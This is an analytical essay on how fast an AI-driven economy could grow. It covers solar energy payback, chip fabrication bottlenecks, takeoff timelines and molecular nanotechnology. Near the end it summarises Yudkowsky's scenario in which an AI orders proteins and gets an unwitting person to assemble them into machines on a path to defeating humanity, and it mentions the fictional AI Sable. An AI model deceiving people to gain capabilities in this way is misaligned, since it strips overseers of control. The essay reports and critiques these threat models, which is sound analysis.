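In the fourth part of his 2026 series, Damon Binder tries to design a power system that is light and quick to build. He calculates that a solar power system could double in about 16 days if robots did all the work and all the electricity went into making more of it. This is an upper limit on the growth of one sector, not a forecast, and the rest of the economy would probably grow more slowly.

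### Why energy limits growth

The **energy payback time** of a power system is how long it takes to produce as much energy as people used to make it. If making a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) and the panel produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if everything else were free and the owners used all the electricity to make more panels, growth would have a limit:

maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

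Here the limit is 0.1 a day, so the panels would take at least seven days to double.

A small industry can exceed this limit for a while by using electricity from other sources, but an economy that ran entirely on solar power couldn't. The solar industry exceeded it in about 2008, when it used 75% more energy to make and install panels than its panels produced, and it probably became a net producer only in 2012, according to research by Michael Dale and Sally Benson described in pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013).

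Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, estimate that today's systems have an energy payback time of about one year, depending on the location. The same rooftop system would take 0.44 years in India and 1.42 in Canada, according to pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021). Such figures usually count a panel's output as the fuel a power station would burn to make the same electricity. Binder counts only the electricity itself and gets 1.6 years from the US input-output tables.

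An all-electric economy using these panels could grow at only 0.48 a year, doubling in about 17 months. Power generation is its slowest sector. The payback time for power generation alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, while machine tools, the next slowest sector Binder lists, would allow 12.6. With today's mix of fuels, the whole economy could grow at up to 1.15 a year, doubling in seven months, but oil would soon run short. A power system that took less energy to build would therefore help an electric economy more than almost any other improvement.

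### Plastic film instead of glass

Binder's panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Robots would roll it out over the ground and staple it down, much as farmers cover soil with plastic sheeting. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly. The upper layer uses visible light, and the lower one uses the near-infrared light that passes through. Each layer is 0.5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) thick. Silicon wafers are about 140 micrometres thick, according to an earlier edition of Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report*.

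Iron-air batteries supply power at night. Charging them turns iron oxide into iron, and the iron rusts again as they discharge. They return only about 55% of the electricity used to charge them, but their main ingredient is iron ore, which takes almost no energy to obtain. Aluminium lines on steel towers carry the power to factories 1,000 kilometres away. Binder designs every part to last one year. He rejects nuclear fission and fusion because large plants take too long to build.

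Thinness matters so much because the energy needed to make a kilogram of material usually varies by less than a factor of ten for most materials, while one layer can be thousands of times thicker than another. A square metre of the film weighs about 100 grams and takes 4 MJ to make. A square metre of silicon panel takes roughly 1,000 MJ, based on figures in *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026). Replacing the film every year for 25 years would therefore take about a tenth of the energy needed to make one silicon panel of the same area.

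Older technologies show the same pattern. Zhou and Carbajales-Dale (2018, *Assessing the photovoltaic technology landscape*) found that thin-film panels generally returned more energy for each unit invested than silicon panels did, although silicon was more efficient. They counted short-lived panels several times over to allow for replacements. They left out perovskites because too few studies existed.

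Making the film more efficient would help little, because the film accounts for just a sixth of the energy needed to build the system. Binder assumes that the film turns 25% of sunlight into electricity. Reaching the theoretical limit for two layers, about 46%, would shorten the whole system's energy payback time only from 10.4 days to 9.6.

Short-lived equipment suits this system even better than it suits an economy that doubles every year. At 16 days per doubling, the original panels supply only 2% of the power after three months, so building panels with glass and thick frames to last 25 years would mostly waste energy.

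### From payback time to doubling time

The table gives the energy needed for each watt of average power delivered to the factories.

| Part of the system | Energy to make it (MJ per watt) | Days of output needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 0.572 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.174 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

Over this distance, the batteries save more energy than it takes to make them. Without them, the lines would have to carry the full noon output and would need about 2.5 times as much aluminium, which would raise the payback time to 12.3 days.

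If factories were free, the system could grow by 1/10.4, or 0.096, a day and double in about a week. But factories take energy to build as well. An aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 million MJ, as much as goes into the aluminium it produces in 16 days. This hardly matters if the cell runs for decades, but in a system that doubles every two weeks, most cells are only a few weeks old. Binder adds up the energy in the equipment for 36 processes and gets

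1 = 10.4*r* + 154*r*²

Here *r* is the growth rate per day, and the 1 stands for all the electricity the system produces. The share that goes into new panels, batteries and lines is 10.4*r*, and the share that goes into new factories is 154*r*². The solution is *r* ≈ 0.054, which means the system doubles in 13 days. At that rate, 56% of the electricity goes into panels, batteries and lines, and 44% goes into factories.

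Delays lengthen the doubling time to 16 days. Energy that workers use *t* days before a panel or factory starts operating counts *e*^(*rt*) times as much, because it could have produced further growth in the meantime. Binder allows two or three days for making and installing most materials, partly because a panel laid at sunset has to wait for morning. He allows two to three weeks for building most factories, and up to five weeks for those with the hottest furnaces. If the factories stood beside the panels, the system would need no long power lines and could double in ten days.

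### Thermodynamic floors and scarce elements

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to make a material, called the Gibbs free energy of synthesis. Separating a kilogram of aluminium from its oxide takes at least 29 MJ by any method. Current production takes 76 MJ, but this includes the fuel that power stations waste. Excluding that waste, the best aluminium and iron plants use about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely improved that ratio.

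If every process reached its minimum energy use, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4. Superintelligent chemists would therefore still need at least about a third as much energy to make the system's materials. A design that used less material could save much more.

Some elements would run short before energy did. The table compares Binder's estimates of the amounts needed for an 18-terawatt system with known reserves, which are deposits that miners could profitably extract today. Eighteen terawatts is about the world's present energy use.

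| Element | Needed for 18 terawatts (million tonnes) | Known reserves (million tonnes) | System size that would use them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | at most 0.19 | about 60 terawatts |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 6.3 | about 70 terawatts |
| Tin | 0.22 | 6.0 | about 480 terawatts |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 140 | about 540 terawatts |
| Copper | 15.9 | 980 | about 1,100 terawatts |

Caesium and iodine would run out before energy use had doubled twice from today's level. Binder thinks engineers could find a perovskite without caesium, and that companies could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost. On his figures, known copper reserves would be enough for panels covering less than a fifth of the world's land, though he says copper would run short only after panels covered most of it.

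Mining could be a problem much earlier. The world produces a little over 30,000 tonnes of iodine a year, so the 1.6 million tonnes needed for the first 18 terawatts would take about 50 years at today's rate. Mines and processing plants would have to multiply as fast as the panels.

### How much each assumption matters

Binder's equation can be solved again with less favourable assumptions. The results below include the delays described above. All except the first are new calculations.

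| Assumption changed | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 16 days |
| Panels, lines and batteries last only 30 days | 21 days |
| Half the electricity goes to other uses | 24 days |
| Every factory takes six months to build | 33 days |
| Six-month factories, half the electricity for other uses, and equipment that takes as much energy to build as today's | 74 days |

The most obvious weakness of perovskites is durability, and RenewEconomy reports that doubts about it have held back sales. The website Live in the Future estimates from field data that an owner would need 3 to 25 sets of perovskite modules to match 25 years of output from silicon, which implies that each set lasts one to eight years. The estimate is rough, but even a one-year life would be enough for Binder's design.

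If those modules sit behind glass, his film would be less protected, because glass keeps out water much better than thin plastic does. The film would also have to survive wind and hail. But the growth rate doesn't depend much on the film lasting a full year, since a life of 30 days adds only five days to the doubling time. The film would generate the energy used to make it in 1.8 days, so even one that lasted only ten days would produce several times that energy. Engineers could test whether a film lasts long enough by watching it for a month, instead of using heat to imitate decades of ageing.

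The batteries also need a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, well short of a year (8,760 hours). If it doesn't last, simpler catalysts could replace it, and Binder estimates that they would lower the batteries' efficiency only from 55% to about 50%.

Bad weather is a bigger concern, because the batteries hold only about half a day's output, enough for a night but not a cloudy week. Beck calculates that a Central European mix of wind and solar power would return 10.7 to 16 times the energy invested in it without storage, but only 0.7 to 2.3 times with 24 hours of batteries. At the low end, it would never produce as much energy as was invested in it. Binder's result is much better because his batteries are mostly iron ore. He says lithium-ion batteries contain about ten times as much material for the same storage. If they also took ten times as much energy to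 make, his system would need about four weeks to produce the energy used to build it. Deserts would suit the system far better than Germany. Some factories could also stop on cloudy days, though aluminium smelters couldn't because their molten baths freeze within hours.

The 16-day figure also assumes that materials never wait between factories. Binder finds that the doubling time across his designs stays between about ten days and a month even with 12 days of waiting at every step.

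Building factories in two to three weeks is harder to believe. The AI model Claude estimated those construction times, and even Tesla's Shanghai plant took almost six months to build. If each factory took six months, the system would double in about a month.

### Land, robots and the rest of the economy

An 18-terawatt system, including the extra panels that charge the batteries, would cover about 680,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Texas. The Economist's *Perovskite crystals may represent the future of solar power* puts the area of all the world's solar panels at the end of 2023 at almost 10,000 square kilometres. If the 18-terawatt system kept doubling every 16 days, it would cover all the land on Earth in fewer than eight doublings, or about four months. Growth this fast would therefore have to end soon after the system matched today's energy use. Landowners and governments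 might stop it much earlier, especially since the first 18 terawatts would contain 1.1 million tonnes of lead, much of it in plastic film that lasts a year.

Binder assumes unlimited robot labour. He takes installation times from tables for human crews, such as 24 hours of work per tonne of transmission tower. On those figures, expanding the system from 9 to 18 terawatts in 16 days would take about 13 million robots working day and night, just for installation. Converted car plants might supply that many in a year. But the next doubling would need twice as many robots 16 days later, and a robot workforce that takes about a year to double couldn't keep up.

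Other industries would probably hold the economy back too. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep pace, but he thinks vehicles, robots and computer chips could be slower because they have longer supply chains. According to his input-output figures, even if energy were free, today's production methods would allow growth of about 1.5 a year instead of 1.15, so the economy would still take five and a half months to double. Doubling within weeks would require engineers to redesign the other industries as thoroughly as Binder has redesigned power.

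### The fastest real solar build-out

The world had 2,393 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, according to *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026). Capacity measures peak output, and average output is several times lower. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects 547 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026, down from 634 in 2025. This would be the first fall in annual additions in more than a decade. Total capacity would still grow by about 23%, a rate that would double it in a little over three years if it continued.

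Growth will probably slow further. The IEA forecasts 3.6 terawatts of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*), which implies a doubling time of about four and a half years.

China has built the most solar capacity. It had 1.33 terawatts at the end of October 2026, 16.3% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). In its fastest month, May 2025, China connected about 93 gigawatts as developers hurried to finish before less generous payment rules took effect. That raised its capacity by about 9%, a pace that would double it in under eight months. However, developers had started many of those projects long before, so the month's total overstates how fast they could build.

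Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that the research company BloombergNEF now expects China to add 243 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2026, down from 383 in 2025. Developers there must now compete in auctions instead of receiving fixed payments, and many countries have more solar power at midday than they can use. Energy payback isn't limiting the industry's growth, since even a payback time of 1.6 years would let capacity double every 13 months, about three times as fast as now.

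A self-copying system would supply its own factories, so it could avoid the shortage of buyers. But it would have to start from a very small perovskite industry. An older forecast by the firm Rethink Energy, cited by RenewEconomy, was that world perovskite production would pass 2 gigawatts in 2026. Binder's 18-terawatt system would need film with a peak output of about 170,000 gigawatts. Once the film, batteries and robots all worked, growing from 2 gigawatts to that size would take about 16 doublings, or nine months at 16 days each.

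## Computer chips and the knowledge needed to make them

To grow, an AI would need chips more than any other product, because it runs on them. Chips also wear out, so an AI without new ones would eventually shrink.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that chips of today's general kind could become about 200 times as energy-efficient, and that the physical limit for ordinary computing is roughly three million times today's efficiency. It also estimates that the number of chips could rise 300,000-fold if AI used 10–30% of the world's electricity instead of 0.1–0.3%, and if solar power on Earth supplied 3,000 times today's energy. How fast anyone could approach these limits depends on some of the most complicated factories in the world.

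### From quartz to a packaged processor

Chip silicon starts as quartz. Furnaces remove the oxygen, chemical plants purify the silicon, and crystal growers melt it in crucibles and slowly pull out a single cylindrical crystal about 30 centimetres wide. Saws then cut the crystal into wafers less than a millimetre thick. The crucibles are made of very pure quartz, and The Machine Behind AI's *Chapter 22* estimates that 70–90% of the world's chip-grade quartz comes from two mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina.

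At the fabrication plant, or fab, machines coat, etch and treat each wafer in more than a thousand steps over about three months. The hardest step is lithography, which prints the circuit pattern with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which air and glass absorb, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second.

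The last stage is packaging. *Physical layer*, an online guide to AI hardware, describes how an Nvidia data-centre processor is joined to several stacks of fast memory on one silicon base.

| Step | Main firms |
|---|---|
| Very pure quartz | Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, at Spruce Pine |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO in Japan, which make about half |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss in Germany |
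| Lasers for EUV machines | Trumpf in Germany |
| EUV machines | ASML in the Netherlands, the only supplier |
| Advanced processors | TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them; Samsung and Intel make some |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Packaging | TSMC and ASE in Taiwan |

Doubling the supply of AI processors also means doubling the supply of memory, packaging, network parts and power equipment. Firms can expand all of these at the same time, so the slowest to expand limits how fast the total supply can grow. According to *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, the bottleneck was packaging in 2023 and then power and data centres, is now wafer processing and memory, and will be EUV machines from 2028 to 2030.

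### How long a plant and a lithography machine take

In October 2026 TSMC announced another fab for its 3-nanometre chips in Tainan, Taiwan. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that production should start in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. That is about as fast as anyone builds a fab, and in the United States it can take more than three years.

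ASML needs four or five months to assemble an EUV machine, and installing it in the fab brings the total to seven to nine months. Buyers have usually had to order 12 to 18 months ahead, and the queue is getting longer. In *ASML Holding NV*, the transcript of a 2026 call with investors, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said many new orders were for 2028.

ASML can make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 (ASML, 2026). It plans to increase output by 30% in 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028, which would bring output to about 85 and then 110 machines a year. At that rate, annual output doubles in about 2.6 years. By October, these increases looked too small, and ASML was looking for ways to go beyond the second one, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

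### The case that AI office workers would barely help

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* is a post by an engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States. The engineer imagines AI that does all office work at ten times human speed, and argues that chip output would still grow only slightly faster for the next two or three years. The argument has four steps:

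1. Advanced fabs need EUV machines. AI could do ASML's design and planning, but its suppliers would still have to grind mirrors, and its staff would still have to assemble and test each machine.
2. A new fab has to raise its yield, the share of chips that work. This has usually taken one to two years on the most advanced chips. A change in step 50 may cause a defect in step 350, and nobody can simulate all these interactions, so engineers have to process real wafers, study the failures and try again.
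3. Some waits have nothing to do with intelligence. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and equipment has to run for weeks or months before certain faults appear.
4. Building a fab takes 18 to 38 months. Better scheduling might save three to six of them.

The engineer concludes that advanced chip capacity would grow by 17–18% a year instead of the 14% that the industry association SEMI projects. After three years, the world would have only 8–11% more capacity than it would have had without the AI. The engineer is 70–80% confident about the obstacles but calls the size of the effect a guess.

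The engineer thinks humanoid robots would make little difference, because advanced fabs already run automatically except for maintenance and repair. A robot could cause enormous losses by fitting the wrong seal, so a fab would test robots for months before trusting them. Technicians are scarce, but entry-level training takes only 8 to 10 weeks, and AI could help teach them.

Orders from AI companies have already weakened part of this case. If ASML's output keeps growing by 30% a year, the number of its machines in use will eventually grow about that fast too, which is twice the engineer's baseline. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML raise output from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's plans would reach a little over half of that by 2028 without such AI, so money and firm orders can evidently speed up growth more than the baseline suggests.

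AI could also get more out of the machines that fabs already have. If it raised a fab's yield from 70% to 90%, the same wafers would give 29% more working chips, about as much as two years of growth at 14%. AI can't make a wafer move through the fab much faster, but it might reduce the number of attempts needed to improve yield. At three months per attempt, one to two years of yield work means four to eight attempts in a row, so halving that number would save 6 to 12 months.

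The number of chips is also a poor measure of how much work AI can do, because better designs and software let each chip do more work. The engineer accepts that better algorithms could make the manufacturing limits largely irrelevant. Even current production could support a very large AI workforce. Patel estimates that 3.5 EUV machines can print a gigawatt's worth of AI chips a year, so the 65 machines of 2026 could print about 19 gigawatts' worth if they printed nothing else. At Binder's rate of 130 workers per 12-kilowatt server, each year's chips could replace about 200 million workers, though that rate is very uncertain.

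The engineer's argument is therefore convincing about how many more chips AI could produce in its first two or three years. It is a much weaker reason to expect little additional AI labour, and it doesn't cover the following decade, when new plants and suppliers could open.

### Why ten days and three years can both be right

These long waits seem to contradict Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which lists a payback time of only 0.028 years, or about ten days, for computing equipment, compared with 1.6 years for solar power.

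Building a data centre, including the work of all its suppliers, uses about as much computing as the data centre can do in ten days. The ten days measure the resources used, while the years it takes to open a fab are a delay. A product can need few resources and still take a long time to make. An oak, for example, costs almost nothing to plant but takes decades to become timber.

As with Binder's solar factories, a delay adds to the cost when the economy is growing fast:

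effective payback time = payback time × 2^(delay / doubling time)

If the economy doubles every year and a fab takes three years to build, the ten days become 10 × 2³, or 80 days. That is still short enough for computing to double every year, but seven fabs would have to be under construction for every one in operation. This is why Binder told a sceptical reader of Part 1 of the series that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times.

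The reader wasn't persuaded that massive spending could expand such a complex industry so quickly. The reader has a point, because the calculation describes an industry that has already been growing at this pace for three years. If investors decided today to build seven new fabs for every existing one, the new fabs would produce no chips until 2028 or later, and ASML couldn't supply the machines for most of them.

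Binder's data probably also understate the cost of making chips. His equipment figures cover only about 70 broad industry groups, so chip fabs get the average for all computer and electronics makers. Advanced fabs need much more equipment than this average per dollar of output. Binder admits that a chip bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. Another reader asked whether the problem was limited to the most advanced chips. It may be, since older designs don't need EUV machines and would be good enough for many robot parts.

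### If every chip worker vanished

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the workers' knowledge may be the hardest thing to copy. Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* discusses his thought experiment, in which everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings that stop one particular machine from causing a problem. Know-how like this, which nobody has written down, is called **tacit knowledge**.

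Chipmakers' behaviour suggests that Lee is right about the importance of this knowledge. When Intel opens a new fab, it traditionally copies the equipment, settings and even the pipework of an existing one, because its engineers can't be sure which details matter. TSMC started building its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and planned to open it in 2024. In 2023 it announced a delay, blaming a shortage of people skilled enough to install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Production began in late 2024, about three and a half years after construction started, even though TSMC had its experts, its suppliers and a working fab to copy.

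Elon Musk may be facing the same problem with Terafab, his planned chip project in Texas. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that TSMC is considering working with him, which suggests that even someone with his money needs an experienced partner.

The first of Ajeya Cotra's two replies is that AI companies will already have trained their systems on this work, because automating it would be so profitable. Lee doubted this at first because he thought most routine jobs in a fab were already automated and replacing the remaining people might not make it run much faster. Cotra answered that the main gain would come from building more fabs, which AI companies badly want. Lee accepted that people would push for this.

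Her second reply is that AI may become so good at learning that it doesn't need the training. When something unexpected happened, it would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The first reply depends on someone recording what technicians see, touch and decide, but the companies that employ them guard their methods closely. The second depends on how long each trial takes. An AI could learn to replace a pump in an afternoon, but a wrong setting might show up only when the wafers are finished three months later.

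A few years is a more reasonable guess than decades for how long a very capable AI would take to restart intact fabs. The machines would still hold their settings and sensor records. In five years, the AI could run 20 three-month rounds with thousands of wafers each, trying different settings on many of them. The delay would grow considerably if the AI also had to relearn how to make mirrors, lasers and pure chemicals.

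### Automation inside today's fabs

Cotra would like someone to measure how much of TSMC's physical work is already automated. There is little public evidence on this. Overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines, and software schedules their route, while people still maintain and repair the equipment. The Samsung engineer builds AI that finds defects and their causes. TSMC has also adopted an Nvidia program that speeds up the calculations for lithography patterns.

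Toolmakers use AI too. ASML (2025) bought about 11% of the French AI company Mistral, partly to develop its products faster, but did not say how much time this had saved.

TSMC seems to be growing in 2026 by building more fabs. *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) reports that it is building 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad, and that its forecast of the equipment it needs nearly doubled within six months. It is also converting some older production lines to make 3-nanometre chips. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) forecasts that its revenue in dollars will rise by 44% this year. Higher prices and more valuable chips can also raise revenue, so this forecast doesn't imply a 44% increase in wafers or show that AI has made the fabs more productive. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive,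 said in June that demand had outstripped supply.

### A twenty-year route to a thousandfold expansion

The 2026 post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* combines slow chip growth with robots that build robots. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, here means AI that can build the next AI model without human help.

| Period | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2028–2032 | AI automates the building of new AI models |
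| 2030–2034 | AI makes robots useful for most kinds of work |
| 2034–2039 | An industry run by robots can produce as many chips and data centres as today's human industry |
| 2044–2050 | That industry can produce a thousand times as many |

Five assumptions produce these dates:

- AI systems learn new skills slowly. They think much faster than people, but they master a new skill only when someone trains the next model, which takes weeks or months.
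- They are no quicker than people at inventing a better way to learn.
- Growth in computing power slows after 2028, and more sharply from about 2032, because EUV machines and skilled workers run short.
- Once robots are useful, industry needs three to five years to convert to making them, much as it took five or six years to reorganise around AI chips.
- The robot industry then doubles every year for ten years.

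The author presents the result as the longest a takeoff could take if nobody finds a better method, and gives a 50% chance that a takeoff happens by 2032. Without a ban or some other disruption, the author doesn't expect it to happen later than 2060.

Several readers thought the dates were too late. One expected investors to mass-produce robots before they were profitable, as they did with data centres. Another argued that chipmakers would foresee the shortage and build enough fabs, and that new chips would be faster. The author replied that transistors no longer shrink much and that newer designs need more time in EUV machines per wafer. ASML's plans partly support both sides. The company is expanding by 30% a year in response to demand, but that is far below the 2.5-fold yearly growth in AI computing power that MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in early 2025.

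The last assumption matters most. If the robot industry doubled every four to eight months, Binder's central estimate, the thousandfold expansion would come between about 2037 and 2046. If it doubled every two years, the expansion would come between 2054 and 2059. A true upper limit would have to assume slow doubling, but one year is faster than any chip supplier has sustained for long. At ASML's planned growth rate of 30% a year, output of EUV machines would take 26 years to increase a thousandfold.

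The author also assumes that a thousand times as many chips would make each round of AI training a thousand times shorter, so a three-month training run would finish in about two hours. That is doubtful, because each training step depends on the one before, and adding chips eventually stops making the steps faster. The extra chips could instead run a thousand experiments at once. By the formula for duplicated research in MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, this would speed up progress about 180 times, so a century of AI research would still take less than seven months.

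## Molecular nanotechnology as a route around factories

Even a quickly built chip factory takes more than a year to open, and none of the estimates so far has the whole economy doubling within weeks. People who expect AI to transform the physical world that fast usually assume it would bypass factories by designing microscopic machines that build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. One such machine could multiply into trillions without any mines, fabs or robot workers. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought expect nanotechnology only after robot factories, but in the fastest scenarios it comes first.

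### A factory that fits on a desk

The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in the most detail. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described hypothetical "assemblers" that could build almost anything with atomic precision. *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his MIT doctoral thesis, analyses a factory that would fit on a desk. Conveyors inside it would carry small molecules to tiny mechanical arms, which would press them together so that they react at exactly the right spot. Larger arms would join the resulting parts into bigger ones until the factory had made either an object large enough to hold or another factory.

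Drexler expects such factories to be very fast because small parts travel shorter distances. An arm a millionth the length of an ordinary robot arm, with its tip moving at the same speed, can complete a million times as many movements per second. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists the performance figures in *Nanosystems*. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and a factory could make a one-kilogram object or double its own capacity in under 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours).

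These speeds require an enormous number of devices. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation added one atom, a single device would take 1.6 trillion years to make a kilogram, and 5 × 10¹⁵ devices would take 2.8 hours. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, argues that the method makes economic sense only if vast numbers of devices work in parallel. Nobody could build that many one by one, so the devices would have to make each other.

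According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, a desktop nanofactory would still need natural gas, propane or acetylene, small amounts of a few other simple molecules, electricity, and cooling. Its owner would not need mines or chip fabs, but would depend on gas wells and power stations unless the machine could get its carbon from the air and its energy from the Sun.

### The dispute with Smalley

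Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", according to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. He argued that controlling all the atoms in a reaction would take several fingers, which would be too fat to fit in the space, and that atoms would stick to the fingers instead of staying where the machine put them.

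Drexler answered in an open letter. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) prints it with three further letters between the two men. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers and wanted to position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded without help. He added that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, also control reactions without fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water, so machines like them could never make steel, silicon or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. He asked Drexler what chemistry could be equally precise without water.

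Drexler replied that conveyors and arms, rather than water, would bring the right molecules together, and would keep molecules apart until needed, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. In his last letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually causes the wrong reaction. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

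Smalley's claim about water was weak, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in solvents containing almost none. In a 2004 letter, included in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim. The short list of reactions is a better objection, because a nanofactory has to make every part of another nanofactory, and one missing reaction could break the cycle. Only experiments can show whether the list is long enough, and neither man had done them.

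The US Congress had meanwhile asked for an independent review. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found no fundamental physical barrier to patterning matter at the scale of atoms. If the smallest mass-produced chip features kept halving in size every five years, they would reach that scale in about 40 years. The review compared Drexler's work to Tsiolkovsky's early calculations about rockets, the same example Epoch AI uses. But it concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of the factories Drexler proposed. A calculation can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it, and the tools for building these structures didn't exist.

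The error rate matters because even rare mistakes add up. If one step in a million goes wrong, a machine that takes a billion steps to build will contain about a thousand mistakes. Ordinary factories test parts and throw away the bad ones, and cells correct many of their own copying errors. A nanofactory would also need a way to catch or correct errors, but its parts would be far too small for ordinary inspection.

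### An AI that orders its first tools

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines an AI that learns to design proteins with chosen functions. The AI orders the proteins from commercial laboratories and gets a person to combine them without understanding their purpose. They form a crude molecular machine, which builds a better one, and so on up to full molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky suggests that this could take about a week from the moment the AI can design such proteins, which leaves almost no time for any stage to fail.

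In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely less on any one route. They argue that people can't predict how a superintelligence would defeat them, only that it would, just as a chess player can be sure of losing to a much stronger program without knowing its moves. They also cite living things as evidence that remarkable molecular machines are possible. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable depends on people and their industry for some time before it can replace them.

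Readers of a critical post about nanotechnology disagreed about this kind of argument. One imagined a woman who insists that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert tells her the boilers are fine, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The reader thought she could still be right but should be a little less confident. Another replied that the real prediction was sabotage, and the boilers were only one example of how it could happen. Either way, the figure of a week applies to only one route. If that route fails, another could be just as dangerous but take years.

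The route depends on four premises:

1. Physics allows machines that build a wide range of products, including copies of themselves, by positioning molecules.
2. Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves.
3. A superintelligence could design the machines with few experiments.
4. Existing suppliers could provide the first tools.

Nothing known in physics rules out such machines. The experts Open Philanthropy interviewed generally found some form of the technology plausible, although Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, thought it would work with only a limited range of materials. Suppliers could plausibly provide biological tools, since companies already sell custom DNA and proteins, but nobody sells tools for building diamond one molecule at a time.

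### What living cells prove

Some bacteria can copy themselves in about 20 minutes, so self-copying molecular machines are clearly possible. This speed is partly due to their ribosomes, each of which can link up to 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, per second. At that rate, a ribosome can link about 7,500 amino acids, as many as its own proteins contain, in about six minutes.

But a ribosome can't copy itself alone. The National Research Council describes how its roughly 55 proteins and several RNA molecules can assemble themselves in a test tube. Other ribosomes must make the proteins first, though, and other parts of the cell supply the RNA. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reduced a bacterium's genome to 473 genes, close to the fewest it could live and grow with, and they didn't know what 149 of those genes did.

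Cells are also soft and full of water. Drexler proposes starting with similar materials, by using biological molecules to build a kind of 3D printer that works in liquid and is accurate to about a nanometre. People would then use such machines to make harder and more precise ones. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nanometres long, so the printer would be too coarse to position small molecules. The physicist Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how to get from soft machines to hard ones, though he couldn't rule it out. Yudkowsky's scenario also requires getting from soft machines to hard ones, and the existence of cells is no evidence that anyone can do this.

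Self-copying is hard at any size. People have built large machines for centuries but have never made a set of them that produces all its own parts without human help.

### How much an AI could learn without experiments

Yudkowsky's fable *That Alien Message*, published in May 2008, argues that people learn far less from their data than they could. In the story, humanity receives a series of pictures from another universe through flickering stars, one every ten years, each containing about half a megabyte. From the first three, physicists work out most of the laws of motion in that universe. Humanity eventually persuades the senders' laboratories to make molecules that assemble themselves into tiny machines. Only three days have passed for the senders, but humanity has had half a billion years to think. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would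 consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

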